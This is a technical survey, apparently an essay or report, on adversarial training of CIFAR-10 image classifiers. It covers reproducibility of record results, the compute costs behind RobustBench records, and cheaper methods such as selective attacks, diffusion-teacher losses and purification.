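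An undetected difference in the rebuild is therefore the more likely explanation. It could be in the batch size, the learning rate or the share of real images in each batch, which Debenedetti and colleagues do not report, so a reader cannot compare them with DeepMind's. They also used the GELU activation function, whereas Wang and colleagues, whose program descends from DeepMind's recipe, used SiLU. The two functions have nearly the same shape, so that choice alone would probably not change the result by more than a few tenths of a point.

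There is also some evidence that the results are brittle. Debenedetti and colleagues are experienced in this field (three of them helped to build RobustBench) and had the released code, but they still failed to reproduce the results. Many of the successful groups also share code. Wang and colleagues ran Rade's program, and later groups copied their setup. If the scores depend on an unnoticed detail in that program, all its users would benefit from it without knowing.

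Even the original teams' own results contain unexplained gaps. Wang and colleagues report two scores, 64.05% and 65.21%, for what look like identical settings, and the difference is about ten times the spread between their repeated runs. Repeated runs of the same program measure only the variation from random numbers, which here seems much smaller than the variation between programs written from the same description.

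A group could find the cause of the gap between the rebuilt program's scores and those of Rade's program by swapping one component at a time until the scores agreed. On a WRN-28-10, each 400-epoch run takes about 92 A100-hours, so ten swaps would cost roughly $1,800 at the Lambda price used earlier. This assumes that the gap also appears on this small network.

### Details that are easy to get wrong

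Most layers in these networks are followed by batch normalisation, which rescales their outputs using the mean and variance of the current batch. It also keeps running averages of both, which the network uses at test time. A ten-step TRADES update runs the network forward 13 times, ten of them on partly built adversarial images. If the program updates the running averages on every pass, they mostly reflect images the network will never have to classify. Training looks normal because it uses each batch's own mean and variance, so the problem appears only at test time. Rade advised leaving the running averages unchanged while computing the attack.

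The program can still carry out that instruction in two ways. It can attack the network in test mode, using the stored averages, or in training mode, using the batch's own values with updates to the stored averages switched off. The two modes give slightly different outputs and therefore slightly different attacks. Weight averaging adds another choice, because the averaged network has different weights from the current one and needs running averages that match them.

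CutMix cuts a patch from one training picture and pastes it into another. DeepMind found that it worked well with generated images. Pang and colleagues' preliminary experiments in 2022 suggested that the benefit depends on the implementation, so Wang and colleagues left it out. In their own test, it lowered robust accuracy by 0.54 points, more than four times the standard deviation between runs. None of the other four augmentation methods they tried did better than ordinary cropping and flipping.

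So two groups tested a technique with the same name and found opposite effects. Papers often leave out implementation choices, such as whether every picture in a batch gets the same patch position and whether the attack runs before or after the cut. The disagreement is better evidence of sensitivity to implementation than the timm rebuild, because the suspected cause is known, but the effect is only half a point.

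With enough generated images, adversarial training becomes easier to reproduce in one respect, because a group that keeps the wrong checkpoint no longer misses the published score by much. In Wang and colleagues' 400-epoch runs, the score fell 9.08 points from the best checkpoint to the last without generated images, 5.43 with 100,000, 0.80 with 200,000, and hardly at all with 500,000 or more.

Wang and colleagues' program picks generated images at random with replacement, so it can pick the same image again before it has used the others. Their record run drew about 80 million times from a pool of 50 million. By chance, it should have missed about a fifth of the pool, or about ten million images, which had taken nearly 90 A100-hours to generate. Bartoldson and colleagues instead went through a shuffled pool in order. Job restarts caused some repeats, but these made no notable difference to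 robustness.

Rounding causes a smaller amount of repetition. A program that always uses full batches of 2,048 needs 25 of them to cover 50,000 images, so it processes 51,200 per epoch. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, a run of 100 epochs on five million images would show the network 120,000 of them a second time. Two groups that both report 2,000 epochs can also differ by 2.4% in the amount of training, which is too little to matter for the score.

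### Groups that started from existing code

Rade's program has a much better record than the timm rebuild. Wang and colleagues used it for their 2023 paper, and one of their side experiments is nearly a direct comparison with DeepMind's. They trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs on a million images from an older diffusion model, with an FID of 2.98, and reached 61.46%. DeepMind reached 60.73% with the same size of network and the same number of images, at a slightly worse FID of 3.28. The two runs aren't identical, because Wang and colleagues had filtered their images. But Rade's version clearly doesn't have whatever problem lowered the timm rebuild's result by 3.7 points.

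Wang and colleagues then released their own code, trained networks, and pools of 1, 20 and 50 million images. Several groups have since built on this release, and Huang and colleagues collected some of the results in their 2026 comparison. The table gives each group's score next to Wang and colleagues' score for the same network size, number of images and number of epochs.

| Group | What it changed | Network | Images and epochs | Score | Wang and colleagues |
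|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | Architecture | Modified WRN-70-16 | 50M, 2,000 | 71.07% | 70.69% |
| Cui and colleagues, 2024 | Loss | WRN-28-10 | 20M, 2,400 | 67.75% | 67.31% |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | Extra loss term | WRN-28-10 | 1M, 400 | 64.09% | 63.35% |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | Extra loss term | WRN-28-10 | 20M, 2,400 | 67.86% | 67.31% |

In 2025, a fourth group, Juntao Wu and colleagues, used the same recipe to train a vision transformer on 50 million images for 2,000 epochs and reached 71.31%.

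Huang and colleagues, at National Taiwan University, trained a WRN-28-10 with Wang and colleagues' setup and the released images, but added a loss term that pushes the classifier's internal activations towards those of the diffusion model that made the images. The extra term adds about 4% to the training time. On machines with four H100s, each epoch took around two minutes, so a run of 2,400 epochs takes about 320 H100-hours, compared with 552 A100-hours for Wang and colleagues. The whole project took an estimated 6,000 GPU-hours, including tests and early experiments.

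All four scores in the table are 0.4 to 0.7 points higher than Wang and colleagues'. If the released code and images gave other groups much lower scores, some of these groups should have scored below the original despite their improvements. But groups that did score lower may not have published, so the table probably overstates how well the recipe reproduces.

Huang and colleagues took the scores they compare against from the original papers or measured them on the released networks, rather than retraining the plain recipe themselves. Their gain of 0.55 points with 20 million images therefore includes any effect of different hardware or software as well as that of the new loss term. If the plain recipe scored half a point higher on their machines, the new term would have added almost nothing. They do seem to have trained the plain version themselves for a vision transformer with 20 million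 images. It reached 66.41%, against 67.68% with the extra term.

One pair of results hints at a true repeat. For CIFAR-100 with a million generated images, Wang and colleagues reported 68.06% clean and 35.65% robust accuracy for the plain WRN-28-10, while Huang and colleagues list 68.34% and 35.72%. The clean accuracies differ by 28 test images, and a fixed network gives almost exactly the same clean accuracy every time. So either Wang and colleagues released a different network from the one in their table, or Huang and colleagues retrained it. In either case, a second training run, presumably with the same settings, would have come within 0.1 points of the first on robust accuracy.

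### How much do repeated runs vary?

Huang and colleagues trained each of their own networks three times, which adds to the limited evidence from Wang and colleagues' five runs on how much results vary by chance. With the WRN-28-10, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was 0.04 points with one million generated images and 0.03 with 20 million. It was 0.20 for a slightly larger network trained without generated images. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, but all these figures are small next to Debenedetti and colleagues' 3.66-point shortfall.

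The most useful figure for variation between runs is 0.18 points, for a vision transformer trained for 2,000 epochs with 50 million images. Wang and colleagues trained their 2023 record model for the same number of epochs, but only once. If the WRN-70-16 varies as much, two runs of the same recipe would typically differ by about 0.25 points. Peng and colleagues' gain of 0.38 points is only one and a half times that, so chance could explain it.

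### Has anyone retrained a record network?

Peng and colleagues came closest to reproducing the 2023 record. They trained a WRN-70-16 with a modified architecture, using the same number of images and epochs. Its clean accuracy was 93.27%, compared with 93.25% for the original.

Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling-law experiments support the result in a different way. They trained an unmodified WRN-70-16 on 100 million images from each of four generator settings, including the 20-step EDM that Wang and colleagues had used. Each run took as much training computation as the 2023 record. These runs weren't replications, because the mix of images, the batch size and the test attack all differed. But the formula they fitted to such runs gives 70.8% for Wang and colleagues' network, which scored 70.69%. Such close agreement would be unlikely if the original score had depended on some accident of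 that run.

A rerun of the same training by an outside team, with nothing changed, would be stronger evidence. Neither Bartoldson and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report one, although the code, the settings and the 50 million images are public. The training would cost about $5,300 at Lambda's price.

The WRN-94-16 behind the 2024 record is harder to check. Bartoldson and colleagues report one score for it, with no repeat run, and Huang and colleagues' comparison does not include a retrained version. RobustBench lists the network at the published 73.71%, so the weights reach the claimed accuracy. To repeat the training, a group would need 100 million images from each of three generators. It would use the EDM and Discriminator Guidance images about one and a half times each and the PFGM++ images twice, for the 500 million that the run processed. By the earlier estimate, that takes about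 20,700 A100-hours, or $41,000. Training Bartoldson and colleagues' smaller WRN-82-8, which scored 71.59%, would test the same recipe with much less compute, about 2,700 A100-hours if the images were already available.

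## Which groups have set the records, and does cost explain it?

DeepMind held the CIFAR-10 record from October 2020 until 2023. Since then, two partnerships between a university and a company have raised it, followed by a US government laboratory and two university groups, though the university groups' claims are less secure. Cost explains part of this, because a record attempt takes thousands of GPU-hours, which rules out many groups. But only a little over a quarter of the gain since 2021 came from additional training computation, and DeepMind, which could presumably have spent the most, has not regained the record.

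### The records in order

University groups set the early records. Madry and colleagues at MIT, who established adversarial training with PGD, published a network in 2018 that reaches 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. In 2019 a group led from Stanford reached 59.53% by adding real photographs from outside CIFAR-10. AutoAttack was released in 2020, so RobustBench's maintainers measured both scores later.

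The next table continues from October 2020 and covers only networks trained without outside photographs. The scores are AutoAttack accuracies from the RobustBench ranking of 2 April 2026. The last row is MeanSparse, a small module that Amini and colleagues added to someone else's trained network.

| Published | Group | Institutions | Network | Generated images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
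| October 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | DeepMind | WRN-70-16 | None | 57.20% |
| March 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | DeepMind | WRN-106-16 | 1M | 64.64% |
| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | DeepMind | WRN-70-16 | 100M | 66.11% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | Wuhan University, Sea AI Lab | WRN-70-16 | 50M | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | Georgia Institute of Technology, Intel | Modified WRN-70-16 | 50M | 71.07% |
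| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | WRN-94-16 | 300M | 73.71% |
| June 2024 | MeanSparse | University of Massachusetts Amherst | The 2024 WRN-94-16 with an added module | 300M | 75.28% (73.10% under a stronger attack) |

DeepMind did slightly better with real outside photographs, reaching 66.58% in March 2021. No network trained on generated images beat that score until 2023.

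DeepMind reported using TPU v3 chips in 2020, and Wang and colleagues reported using A100s, but Bartoldson and colleagues did not name their GPUs.

The RobustBench list has 98 CIFAR-10 models at this attack limit, none published after 2024. *VanillaBench* gives the same count in July 2026. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report 74.97% on CIFAR-10. They call this a gain of 3.9 points over the previous best, so they must have compared it with Peng and colleagues' 71.07%. The gain over the 2024 record is 1.3 points.

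If that score holds up, the record belongs to a university group with no company partner. Wu and colleagues all work at Jinan University in Guangzhou, and the first affiliation on their paper is a state laboratory for drug research. But they measured the score themselves, and RobustBench does not list the network.

### Cheap changes to a finished network

MeanSparse has the highest AutoAttack score on the leaderboard but ranks second, because the maintainers order models by the lowest accuracy any attack has produced. A stronger attack lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. MeanSparse's module contains an operation that gives attackers misleading gradients. The stronger attack uses BPDA, which replaces that operation with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.

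The same thing has happened to other modified networks. The table compares four of them with the networks they are based on, using the RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Modification | Starting network | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Starting network's best known score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 2024 record, WRN-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse | Peng and colleagues, 2023 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
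| MeanSparse | Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| Neural ODE block | DeepMind, March 2021 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

All four modifications seemed to add robustness under AutoAttack, and all four ended up below the network they started from.

Two other entries in the top ten combine a robust WRN-70-16 with an ordinary network that is more accurate on clean images. Their clean accuracy is about 95%, but their robust accuracy is 69.71% and 68.06%, below the 2023 record of 70.69%. Both were designed to improve the balance between clean and robust accuracy, so their lower robust accuracy isn't a failure.

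Kai Wang reports a higher score in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). He froze several published networks and trained only a new final classifier on each. The 2024 record network's robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, while its clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. He tested on a quarter of the test images, which explains why the unmodified network scores slightly above its official figure. He also designed his own attack for the new classifier, including a smooth approximation of the kind that exposed the weakness in MeanSparse. Given the four results above, the score needs an independent test.

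Cheap modifications have therefore not yet produced a secure record. They also depend on another group having trained the original network.

### Do the best models come from industrial laboratories?

Debenedetti and colleagues observed in 2023 that the best models are "often very large models adversarially trained by industrial labs with significant computational budgets".

Size matters, but it is not enough on its own. On the 2026 list, 14 of the top 20 models contain a WRN-70-16 or something larger, compared with 2 of the other 78. Those two are WRN-70-16 networks trained without generated images or outside photographs, and they rank 43rd and 47th with 57.61% and 57.20%.

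They were also largely right about industry at the time. Every record from October 2020 to 2023 came from a paper with at least one author at a company. DeepMind's three papers account for 12 of the 98 models and six of the ten places from 11th to 20th. The two 2023 records came from collaborations between universities and companies. Zekai Wang, a student at Wuhan University, did the work for one as an intern at Sea AI Lab, the research arm of the Singaporean internet company Sea, where four of the paper's six authors worked. The other, by Peng and colleagues, came from Georgia Tech and Intel.

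An internship can give a student access to a company's GPUs, so these partnerships are consistent with the claim about budgets. Another possible explanation is that the company supplied people who knew the subject.

The claim that the best networks come from industry has not held since 2023. The 2024 record came from Lawrence Livermore, a government laboratory, and MeanSparse and the record claimed in 2025 came from two different universities. Lawrence Livermore runs some of the world's largest supercomputers, however, so the 2024 record still went to a well-funded group. It would be more accurate to say that the best networks come from groups with a lot of computing power, whoever pays for it.

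### How much of the gain came from computing?

The record rose by 7.6 points, from DeepMind's 66.11% in 2021 to 73.71% in 2024. Three comparisons show roughly where that gain came from.

In 2023 Wang and colleagues trained the same network as DeepMind, with the same batch size and number of epochs (2,000), and scored 4.58 points higher. The main difference was that their images came from EDM instead of DDPM. They also generated half as many images, with far fewer network passes per image, so their record probably took less computing than DeepMind's.

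Bartoldson and colleagues then gained 0.90 points with the WRN-82-8, which used about the same training computation as the 2023 network but needed many more generated images. Finally, they gained 2.12 points with the WRN-94-16, which used 6.6 times as much training computation. By this count, 28% of the gain since 2021 came from additional training computation, and the rest came from better images and a better balance between network size and data.

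Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 also beat DeepMind's much larger WRN-70-16, reaching 67.31% after 2,400 epochs with about a sixth of the training operations.

Computing still matters. The same WRN-28-10 reached only 63.35% in a 400-epoch run, and a group needs enough computing for long runs before better images can take it to a record. The search for good settings also takes several times as much computing as the final run. Researchers at Nvidia developed and released EDM, so the groups that set the 2023 and 2024 records did not have to do that work themselves.

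### Expertise, code and interest

Some record holders had worked on this benchmark for years. Tianyu Pang of Sea AI Lab, a co-first author of the 2023 record paper, had already led at least four papers with networks on the leaderboard. DeepMind's group published its three record papers in little more than a year, each building on the previous one. Bhavya Kailkhura of Livermore worked on Debenedetti and colleagues' scaling study before working on the 2024 record. This experience is hard to separate from money, because groups with computing also tend to keep people on a subject longer.

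Access to code may matter more than cost. Before 2023, a group that wanted to match DeepMind had to rebuild its recipe or rely on a volunteer's PyTorch version. Soon after Wang and colleagues released their code and images, groups in mainland China, Taiwan, Singapore and the United States published results above or close to theirs. The recipe needed no less computing than before, but GPU rental prices fell by more than half over the same period, so the timing does not prove that the code made the difference.

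Interest in the benchmark has clearly declined. Sorted by publication year, the 98 models on RobustBench break down as follows:

| Year | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1 | 18 | 25 | 23 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 0 |

If rising computing requirements had driven groups away, entries that need little computing should have kept appearing for longer than those that need a lot, but they did not. The list includes thirteen ResNet-18-type networks, which take a small fraction of the computing of a WRN-70-16, and the newest is from 2022. However, groups may have stopped submitting small networks because these can no longer rank near the top. The fall to zero in new entries may also reflect how often the maintainers update the list, since results from 2025 and 2026 exist but are missing from it.

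The field's move to language models is a likely cause of the decline. Even Bartoldson and colleagues call CIFAR-10 a "toy" dataset, and they justify their work by arguing that if nobody can make a classifier robust on such simple images, making large general-purpose models robust may be impractical. DeepMind is the clearest evidence that cost is not the only explanation. It could still train large networks after 2021, so its researchers must have chosen to do other things.

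Several kinds of evidence could separate these explanations. Public computing centres could compare groups that won a large allocation with similar groups that narrowly missed one. If cost is the main obstacle, the winners should enter the benchmark more often and score higher. To measure the effect of expertise, someone could give newcomers and experienced groups the same code and the same number of GPU-hours. Another test would be to trace what the researchers behind the 2019–2022 entries published next. Records of well-funded attempts that failed would also help, because a leaderboard shows only the successes. If large budgets usually fail to produce a record, they explain much less than the present list suggests.

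### What a university group has to work with

In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers about their computing resources. Most could use between one and eight GPUs at a time, for days or at most weeks. The sample is small, but the machines that research groups name in this literature fit that range. Sehwag and colleagues at Princeton used four RTX 2080 Ti cards, Debenedetti and colleagues had a machine with four V100s, and Huang and colleagues at National Taiwan University mostly used machines with four H100s.

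The next table compares the earlier estimates with the top of that range, eight A100s running day and night with no other users.

| Work | A100-hours | Days on eight A100s (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, 20M images, 2,400 epochs | 725 | 4 |
| The 2023 record run | 3,085 | 16 |
| The 2024 record run | 20,700 | 108 |
| All the published runs behind the 2023 record | 22,000 | 115 |

A well-equipped university group could therefore have trained the 2023 record network but would have struggled to develop the recipe, because the full set of experiments would occupy its best machine for almost four months, even with no mistakes and no other research running on it. The 2024 record run alone would take nearly as long on the same machine. On a single A100, even the 2023 run takes more than four months.

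Newer networks have reduced the computing needed for training. Huang and colleagues trained a vision transformer, ViT-B/2, on Wang and colleagues' 50 million images for 2,000 epochs and reached 72.03%, 1.3 points above the 2023 record. If their average of two minutes per epoch on four H100s holds for this network, one run took under three days, or about 270 H100-hours. Even if an H100 is three times as fast as an A100, the run took less than a third of the computing used to train the 2023 network.

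Taiwan's National Center for High-performance Computing provided computing and storage, so the group did not need a company for this. Their whole project still took 6,000 GPU-hours, or about 62 days on a four-card machine. The computing required no longer prevents a university group with access to a public computing centre from reaching the 2023 level, though it still makes the 2024 record hard to repeat with the same recipe.

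### Do leaderboards report what a model cost?

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote in 2023 that none of the popular robustness benchmarks took training compute into account. RobustBench still did not in April 2026. Its columns list clean accuracy, two robustness scores, a warning about unreliable evaluations, the use of extra data, the architecture and the publication venue. Notes beside many entries give the number of generated images, but not the hardware or the number of epochs or operations.

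Three leaderboard entries are marked as focusing on fast adversarial training. They rank 78th, 80th and 82nd, with 43% to 45% robust accuracy, because a short training time doesn't count toward the ranking. *VanillaBench* measures how much accuracy on clean images models lose by becoming robust, not how much computing their training takes.

For machine learning in general, Schwartz and colleagues had already argued that researchers should treat efficiency as a main measure beside accuracy, and Henderson and colleagues had proposed a standard way to report energy use and emissions. A robustness leaderboard could account for efficiency by ranking submitted models within ranges of training FLOPs, as Debenedetti and colleagues did with their own networks.

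Comparing models trained on similar budgets would separate the effect of better methods from that of larger budgets. Using a WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs with one million generated images, Pang and colleagues reached 61.51% in 2022, Wang and colleagues 63.35% in 2023, and Huang and colleagues 64.09% in 2026 with 4% more training time. A small group could contribute to this steady progress at an almost constant budget, but none of it affects the top of the leaderboard.

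Reporting training FLOPs would take little effort. For wide residual networks, Bartoldson and colleagues' rule gives them from the number of weights and the number of images processed. Authors know both numbers, so the leaderboard would need only one new column.

There are good arguments against ranking by computing budget, however. The maintainers can check robust accuracy by attacking the submitted network, but nobody can tell from the weights how long a group trained it or how many failed runs came first. The rules would also have to settle whether each group must count the computing used to generate its images. The WRN-82-8 takes about 70% more computing than the 2023 record network if image generation counts, and about the same if it doesn't.

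A low limit on computing budgets could also favour the wrong methods, perhaps including weight averaging and particular loss functions, which mattered less in Debenedetti and colleagues' experiments once the networks trained on generated images. Publishing each method's accuracy at several budgets would avoid this problem, but every group would have to train several networks, which is hardest for the groups that a limit is supposed to help.

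## What can a group with few GPUs do?

Four A100s can train a WRN-28-10 to 64.5% robust accuracy in about a day using downloaded images. This is nine points below the 2024 record but a sound baseline for testing new ideas. Researchers have proposed several ways to get more from limited computing power, though few have tested them on the full recipe.

### A short run on downloaded images

Wang and colleagues reached 63.35% in 400 epochs with a million images, almost matching DeepMind's best WRN-28-10 from 2021, which scored 63.38% after 2,000 epochs with 100 million DDPM images. On CIFAR-100, the short recipe reached 35.65%. The previous best score without outside photographs was 34.64%, which DeepMind set with a WRN-70-16 that needed about 15 times as many training operations.

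The table estimates how long 400 epochs take on different cards.

| Card | One GPU | Two GPUs | Four GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 11 days | 6 days | 3 days |
| A100 | 4 days | 2 days | 23 hours |
| H100 | 2 days | 27 hours | 13 hours |

The H100 row uses the two minutes per epoch that Huang and colleagues report for four cards. The V100 row assumes that a small network slows down as much on the older card as a large one did for Debenedetti and colleagues. A single 40 GB A100 can hold the whole batch of 512 images, while a 16 GB V100 would have to process it in parts. AutoAttack adds about 10 A100-hours.

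A larger pool doesn't lengthen training, so a group that downloads its images should take the largest pool it can store. These are Wang and colleagues' scores for the WRN-28-10:

| Generated pool | Epochs | A100-hours for training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 400 | 92 | 63.35% |
| 20M | 400 | 92 | 64.27% |
| 50M | 400 | 92 | 64.53% |
| 1M | 800 | 184 | 63.96% |
| 20M | 800 | 184 | 65.66% |

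Doubling the training time with one million images added 0.6 points, while switching to the 50-million-image pool added 1.2 points without increasing training time. Batch sizes differ between some rows, which may account for a few tenths of a point.

In a short run, the network is still improving when training stops, so a new method might help only because it speeds up learning. In that case, its advantage would disappear in a longer run.

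### Generating or choosing better images

A group with few GPUs can also train on fewer but more useful generated images. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process* (2023), Ouyang, Xie and Cheng argue that generated images help most when they are easy to tell apart. They therefore steer the diffusion model with a contrastive loss, which rewards images whose internal representations differ. In *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation* (2024), Nieth and colleagues score the importance of each image in a small part of an existing pool, extend those scores to the rest, and discard the images with the lowest scores.

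A smaller pool of generated images doesn't shorten training either, unless the chosen images let the group stop earlier. Otherwise, the group saves only disk space and the time it takes to generate images, or just disk space if it would have downloaded them.

Randomly chosen images are also hard to improve on. Wang and colleagues got 62.76% with 500,000 generated images, 0.6 points less than with a million. Generating 500,000 images without filtering takes about four A100-hours. Wang and colleagues' confidence filter did worse than no filter, perhaps because images classified with high confidence are easy ones. Huang and colleagues point to earlier work that found generated images easier to classify than real ones, and suggest that image quality may not be the main reason generated data helps.

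Guided sampling also takes longer per image because it uses a gradient from a second network. If that doubles the time, a guided pool must work as well as an ordinary pool twice its size to make up for the extra sampling time. Guidance is most likely to be worthwhile for datasets with no public pool or with larger images, where sampling is a larger share of the total computation.

### Attacking fewer images

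Attacks take about three-quarters of the training computation, so attacking only some of the images could save much more than pruning the pool. The difficulty is choosing which images to attack.

Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attack only a quarter of the images in each batch and train on the rest unaltered. Their better method favours images with a small margin, where the network scores the correct class close to the highest-scoring wrong class. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reached 40.25% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, compared with 38.02% for attacking every image and 30.23% for attacking a random quarter.

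Ye and colleagues claim that their method needs up to three times less adversarial computation. By the earlier pass counts, ordinary adversarial training takes 23 forward passes per image and their method should take just under 10, or about 2.4 times fewer. The measured time on CIFAR-10 fell only from 256 to 199 minutes, a factor of 1.3, although they describe it as nearly a twofold reduction.

In *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) argue that the margin is the wrong signal for choosing which images to attack, because an image can have a large margin and still lie close to a point where the network's answer changes sharply. Their method, AGAT, makes a cropped, flipped or partly erased copy of each image and measures how much the network's output changes relative to the change in the pixels. It then attacks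 the 20% or 30% of each batch with the largest ratios.

On CIFAR-10, AGAT with 20% of the images attacked reached 38.49% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 36.09% for full adversarial training. The run took 16.1 minutes on one Nvidia L40S, 14% less than the 18.7 minutes for full training. Asante and colleagues also tested the margin method, which reached only 31.92%, no better than choosing images at random, and took five times as long as full training. Ye and colleagues had reported a very different result for that method.

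There are several reasons to doubt both sets of scores:

- The networks were probably undertrained. In the AGAT study, even the network trained without attacks classified only 83% of clean images correctly, where a fully trained one usually gets about 95%. The full adversarial training baselines, at 36% and 38% under PGD, are also below the 43% to 45% that the fast-training entries on RobustBench reach under the stronger AutoAttack.
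- The attack may have been too weak in the margin study. An ordinary network normally has almost no robust accuracy at this attack limit, and Asante and colleagues measured 0.00%, but Ye and colleagues measured 11.55%.
- AGAT's largest time saving may not be real. On CIFAR-100, full training took 36.6 minutes and AGAT 16.0. But CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10, of the same size, and full training there took half as long. AGAT took the same time on both.

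Neither group reports AutoAttack scores, and neither tested its method with generated images or a network larger than a ResNet-18. Methods that work on the 50,000 real images alone don't always help with millions of generated ones. For example, AGAT makes its altered copies with IDBH, an augmentation scheme designed for adversarial training. Without extra data, IDBH gives the best robustness of the schemes Wang and colleagues compared, but with a million generated images it scored 63.24%, slightly below ordinary cropping and flipping.

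Selective attacks are still worth testing on the standard recipe. With TRADES, attacking a quarter of each batch should take about 10 forward passes per image instead of 27, which would cut a 400-epoch run from 92 to about 33 A100-hours. A group could instead use the full 92 A100-hours to train for about 1,100 epochs.

A simpler option is to attack every image with fewer steps. Three steps take 13 passes, about half as many as ten steps, and one step takes nine. Huang and colleagues use three steps on ImageNet, where the attack limit is 4/255. Single-step training can fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network still resists the one-step attack but loses nearly all its robustness to attacks with more steps. A group using few steps therefore has to keep testing the network with a longer attack during training.

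### Adding a loss term from the diffusion model

The best-supported addition that needs little extra compute comes from Huang and colleagues, who use the diffusion model as a teacher as well as a source of images. They add a little noise to each training image, run it through part of the frozen EDM network, and record the activations. A small extra network maps the classifier's activations on the attacked image to the same form, and the loss falls as the two become more similar. The extra network is needed only during training, so predictions take no longer.

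The extra term adds 4% to training time and takes about 1 GB of memory per card. With a million images, training with it for 400 epochs reached 64.09% accuracy under the kind of attack used in training, slightly above the 63.96% that the plain recipe reached in 800 epochs. The extra term therefore helped slightly more than doubling the computing did. It also raised accuracy from 66.70% to 69.19% under a kind of attack that the training didn't include, which limits the total size of the change to an image instead of the change to each pixel value. The longer plain run barely changed accuracy under that attack.

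The result depends on the teacher. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public model not trained specifically on CIFAR-10, gave 63.60%, so a group without a diffusion model for its dataset would gain much less. A classifier trained on the same noisy images made the result worse, at 62.62%. On ImageNet, training collapsed within a few epochs when other well-known pretrained networks replaced the diffusion model.

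The gain from the diffusion teacher shrinks as the rest of the recipe improves:

| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Without the term | With it | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | None | 200 | 55.27% | 57.71% | 2.44 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1M | 400 | 63.35% | 64.09% | 0.74 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20M | 2,400 | 67.31% | 67.86% | 0.55 |
| ViT-B/2 | 20M | 500 | 66.41% | 67.68% | 1.27 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50M | 2,000 | 71.31% | 72.03% | 0.72 |

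The gain for the vision transformer ViT-B/2 was also smaller with more images and longer training. A small group should therefore expect an improvement measured with fewer images and shorter training to be smaller at full scale. Part of the gain may come from different hardware or software, since most of the baselines are taken from other papers.

### Starting from a released network

A group can also download a record network and modify it. Adding MeanSparse, the module that briefly seemed to raise the 2024 record, takes almost no computing. It calculates each channel's average activation on the training images, then replaces activations close to that average with the average itself, to block the small variations an attacker could use.

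MixedNUTS, by Bai and colleagues (2024), combines a robust network with an ordinary, more accurate one. It relies on the robust network being more confident when it is right than when an attack has fooled it. The method increases that difference in confidence using a formula with three adjustable numbers, then averages the two networks' predictions. Its robust accuracy is 69.71%, about a point below the 2023 record, while its accuracy on clean images is two points higher. It needs no training, but both networks have to run for every prediction.

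Testing uses more compute than any other step in both methods. Running AutoAttack on a network as large as the 2024 record takes about 80 A100-hours, and AutoAttack alone may not be enough, since MeanSparse lost more than two points to an attack designed for it. A group that publishes a modified network should plan to design and run such an attack.

Distillation trains a small network to imitate a large robust one. In its simplest form, the large network makes one prediction per clean image, and training still has to attack the small network at every step. With a WRN-70-16 as the teacher and a WRN-28-10 as the student, the extra prediction takes about as much computation as seven forward passes of the student, which adds about a quarter to the computation of each training step. Distillation can produce a better small network, but it doesn't save training time.

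Adversarial training on ImageNet takes less computing when a group starts from a large network pretrained on other photographs, and such networks are freely available. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one of them, a ConvNeXt-B, for 100 epochs on four H100s. Each epoch took about 20 minutes, so a run took about a day and a half. The network reached 49.40% accuracy under AutoAttack with ordinary adversarial training, and 56.42% with four million generated images and the diffusion teacher. The pretraining used far more images than ImageNet contains, so these scores aren't comparable with those of networks trained on ImageNet alone.

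### Cleaning the image before classifying it

Diffusion-based purification avoids adversarial training of the classifier. It adds noise to each incoming image, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. This is meant to remove the attacker's changes along with the noise. DiffPure, from 2022, is the best-known version.

Purification moves the computing from training to prediction. With its standard settings, a DDPM purifier runs the diffusion network 100 times per image. If each run takes as long as one of EDM's, an A100 can classify about 12 images per second, and classifying roughly four million images takes as much computing as training a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs. Cutting the 100 runs to five lowers DDPM's robust accuracy from 47% to 22%, but a different sampler, DDIM, stays at 42% with five runs.

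*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that published scores for diffusion-based purifiers were much too high. DiffPure's score fell from the 70.64% originally reported to 55.96%, and another purifier's fell from 90.10% to 40.97%. Earlier tests had often used approximate gradients to save memory. Purifiers are also random, so the attacker gets a different gradient each time. Liu and colleagues calculated exact gradients and averaged ten of them at every attack step.

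A method called ADDT improves the purifiers by fine-tuning the diffusion model on images altered to fool a classifier. It raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 55.96% to 62.11%. An EDM purifier placed before an ordinary WRN-70-16 classifier reached 69.63%, which looks close to the 2023 record.

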